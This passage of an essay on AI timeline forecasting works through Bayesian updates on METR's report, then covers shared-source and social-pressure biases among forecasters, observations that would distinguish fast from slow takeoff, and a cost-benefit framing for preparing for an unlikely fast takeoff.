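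Suppose a reader initially gives the fast scenario a 20% chance. She judges that a report like METR's had a 60% chance of appearing by now under the fast scenario and a 20% chance under the slow one, since a one-off improvement or noisy data could also produce it. By her estimate, the report is three times as likely under the fast scenario.

Out of 100 possible worlds, she expects 20 to be fast and 80 slow. The report appears in 12 of the fast worlds (60% of 20) and 16 of the slow ones (20% of 80). Of the 28 worlds with a report, 12 are fast, so her belief that the world is fast should rise from 20% to 43%.

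The next day she hears a respected commentator say that the singularity is near, but he has read the same report. Her belief in the fast scenario should stay at 43% unless he adds evidence of his own. If that evidence is 1.2 times as likely under the fast scenario as under the slow one, she should move to 47%. If she instead treats his opinion as a second piece of evidence of equal strength, she counts the report twice. The 12 fast worlds then shrink to 7.2 and the 16 slow ones to 3.2, which wrongly raises her belief to 69%.

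The starting point matters as much as the evidence. The same report moves one person from 5% to 14% and another from 50% to 75%. Much of the difference in starting points comes from the choice of reference class. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast interviews, found that people on opposite sides of the debate about extinction from AI disagree mostly about what causes what and what will happen next, and seldom about present facts. So two reasonable people could read METR's report, both update correctly, and still disagree widely.

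### Shared sources, interests and social pressure

The November forecasts depend heavily on the same evidence. METR's report was the AI Futures Project's biggest reason for changing its dates. Christiano cited it, and Patel put it near the start of his essay. The day after Christiano's interview appeared, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that it had reinforced his own shift towards earlier dates. Patel also thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay. The four forecasters' conclusions may still be right, but their moving together within two weeks is much weaker evidence than if they had moved independently.

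Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. Most of the AI Futures Project's extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several use figures from Anthropic or from METR's study of Anthropic, so an error in those figures would shift those dates together. The group took METR's report to imply that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. If AI caused only 44% of the acceleration, as Tadepalli's formula suggests, that factor falls to about 1.4.

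The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7. Half of those produced a superhuman researcher by February 2027, earlier than any of the simple methods predicted. This result deserves less weight than the others because such histories were very unlikely under the model. The few that matched had the most extreme settings, which also made their later predictions extreme. When the group also required slower progress in May, the predicted dates moved later.

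Company staff have interests on both sides. Predictions of imminent, powerful AI attract investors, and Sarma and colleagues warn of a circle in which companies' forecasts justify their spending and the spending seems to confirm the forecasts. But predictions of disaster invite regulation. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wants AI companies, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft. People rarely call for that to raise a share price. Christiano has also spent his career on AI safety, which looks more important the closer the danger is. LeCun's research programme looks more promising if language models fail. Erdil works for one of the leading AI companies and expects a slower course than Christiano does. A forecaster's employer is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't reliably predict the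 conclusion.

Social pressure is harder to see. In 2008, Aaronson called the singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds" even while arguing that it deserved a response. When an opinion is embarrassing, people who half believe it may keep quiet until someone respectable says it first, and then many speak up at once. Mowshowitz suspects something like this happened in November's revisions. He thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying, but he worries that some have now gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. In a group where early dates are fashionable, a forecaster may instead hesitate to say 2045.

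### Observations that would separate the two scenarios

An observation helps us choose between the scenarios only if it is much more likely under one than the other. Many impressive events are not. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any computer game on the online store Steam and robots will fold laundry at about human speed, yet he expects full automation around 2040. Ordinary economic growth in 2027, more mathematical proofs and higher test scores would also fit both scenarios.

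The observations below would be more telling. They assume that nobody pauses AI development.

| What to watch until the end of 2028 | If the fast scenario is true | If the slow scenario is true |
|---|---|---|
| Pace at which AI companies improve their models | It doubles again, and then again sooner | It stays near twice the old rate or falls back |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Nearly all | It levels off, with people still choosing and judging the work |
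| Time from one model generation to the next | It keeps shrinking | It stays at several months |
| Hiring at AI companies | They stop recruiting human researchers | They still compete for the best ones |
| Projects lasting months, with vague goals | AI finishes them without help | AI often fails or needs correcting |
| Progress with a fixed supply of chips | It continues to accelerate | It slows as researchers wait for experiments |

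Suppose the reader who reached 43% thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will lead nine-tenths of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027 under the fast scenario, and a 5% chance under the slow one. If it happens, her belief in the fast scenario should rise to 90%. If it doesn't, her belief should fall to about 24%. Writing down both numbers in advance makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result.

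Some of the signs are ambiguous. A company might stop hiring because it has run out of money. Slower revenue growth could mean that AI isn't very useful, or that a company is keeping its best models and chips for its own research. Most of the table also covers things only the companies can see. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to adopt a standard measure of how automated their research is, but admit that no company has much reason to go first.

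### When to prepare for something unlikely

Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely may still want to prepare for it, as coastal planners do for an unlikely high sea. Suppose preparation takes 1 unit of resources and a fast takeoff would do 100 units of damage to an unprepared world. Preparation is worthwhile if the probability of a fast takeoff, multiplied by the damage that preparation would prevent, is more than 1.

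| Share of the damage that preparation prevents | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |

If preparation prevents a tenth of the damage, Erdil's 10–20% is already enough to justify it. The table also shows why "it could be catastrophic" is an incomplete argument. If the measures would barely help, even a likely catastrophe doesn't justify them. And people can justify any expense by imagining enough damage, so the case for a particular measure has to rest on what it would achieve.

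Preparing for a fast takeoff that never comes does harm, and the kind of harm depends on the policy. A year's pause in AI development could delay a medicine by a year, and people would die waiting for it. Rules that legislators rush out for 2027 may not suit the AI of 2035 and may be hard to repeal. A country that pauses alone may fall behind the others. And if people hear warnings about 2027 and the year passes quietly, they will be less inclined to listen in 2034, when the warning might be right. Erdil, who takes the danger seriously, thinks it is too early to pause.

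Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they have fixed their security, which is a more limited proposal than a general halt. He thinks the fix would take at least some months, possibly six to twelve. Otherwise, he argues, a company that later slowed down for safety could have its methods stolen by someone who didn't slow down. In the slow scenario, the pause would delay progress in algorithms by up to a year, but the better security would still be useful because it also protects ordinary secrets.

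Sarma and colleagues recommend sorting measures by how much they depend on the date. Governments can pay for better measurement and security now, adjust help for workers as job losses appear, and draw up emergency plans without putting them into effect. They compare this with military planning for a war over Taiwan, which officials do without first agreeing on how likely the war is. Mowshowitz similarly argues that anyone's plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 takeoff would allow, or if it fails when nothing happens in 2027.

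The more expensive measures can wait for a trigger, if people choose the trigger in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that the longer timelines need revising. One is AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and the other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both may be close. METR's time horizon was about a working week in November, and if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach three weeks around May 2027, though with only a 50% success rate. Claude was already leading more than a quarter of the research at Anthropic in August. A government that wants its emergency plans ready before either sign appears may have only a few months to write them.
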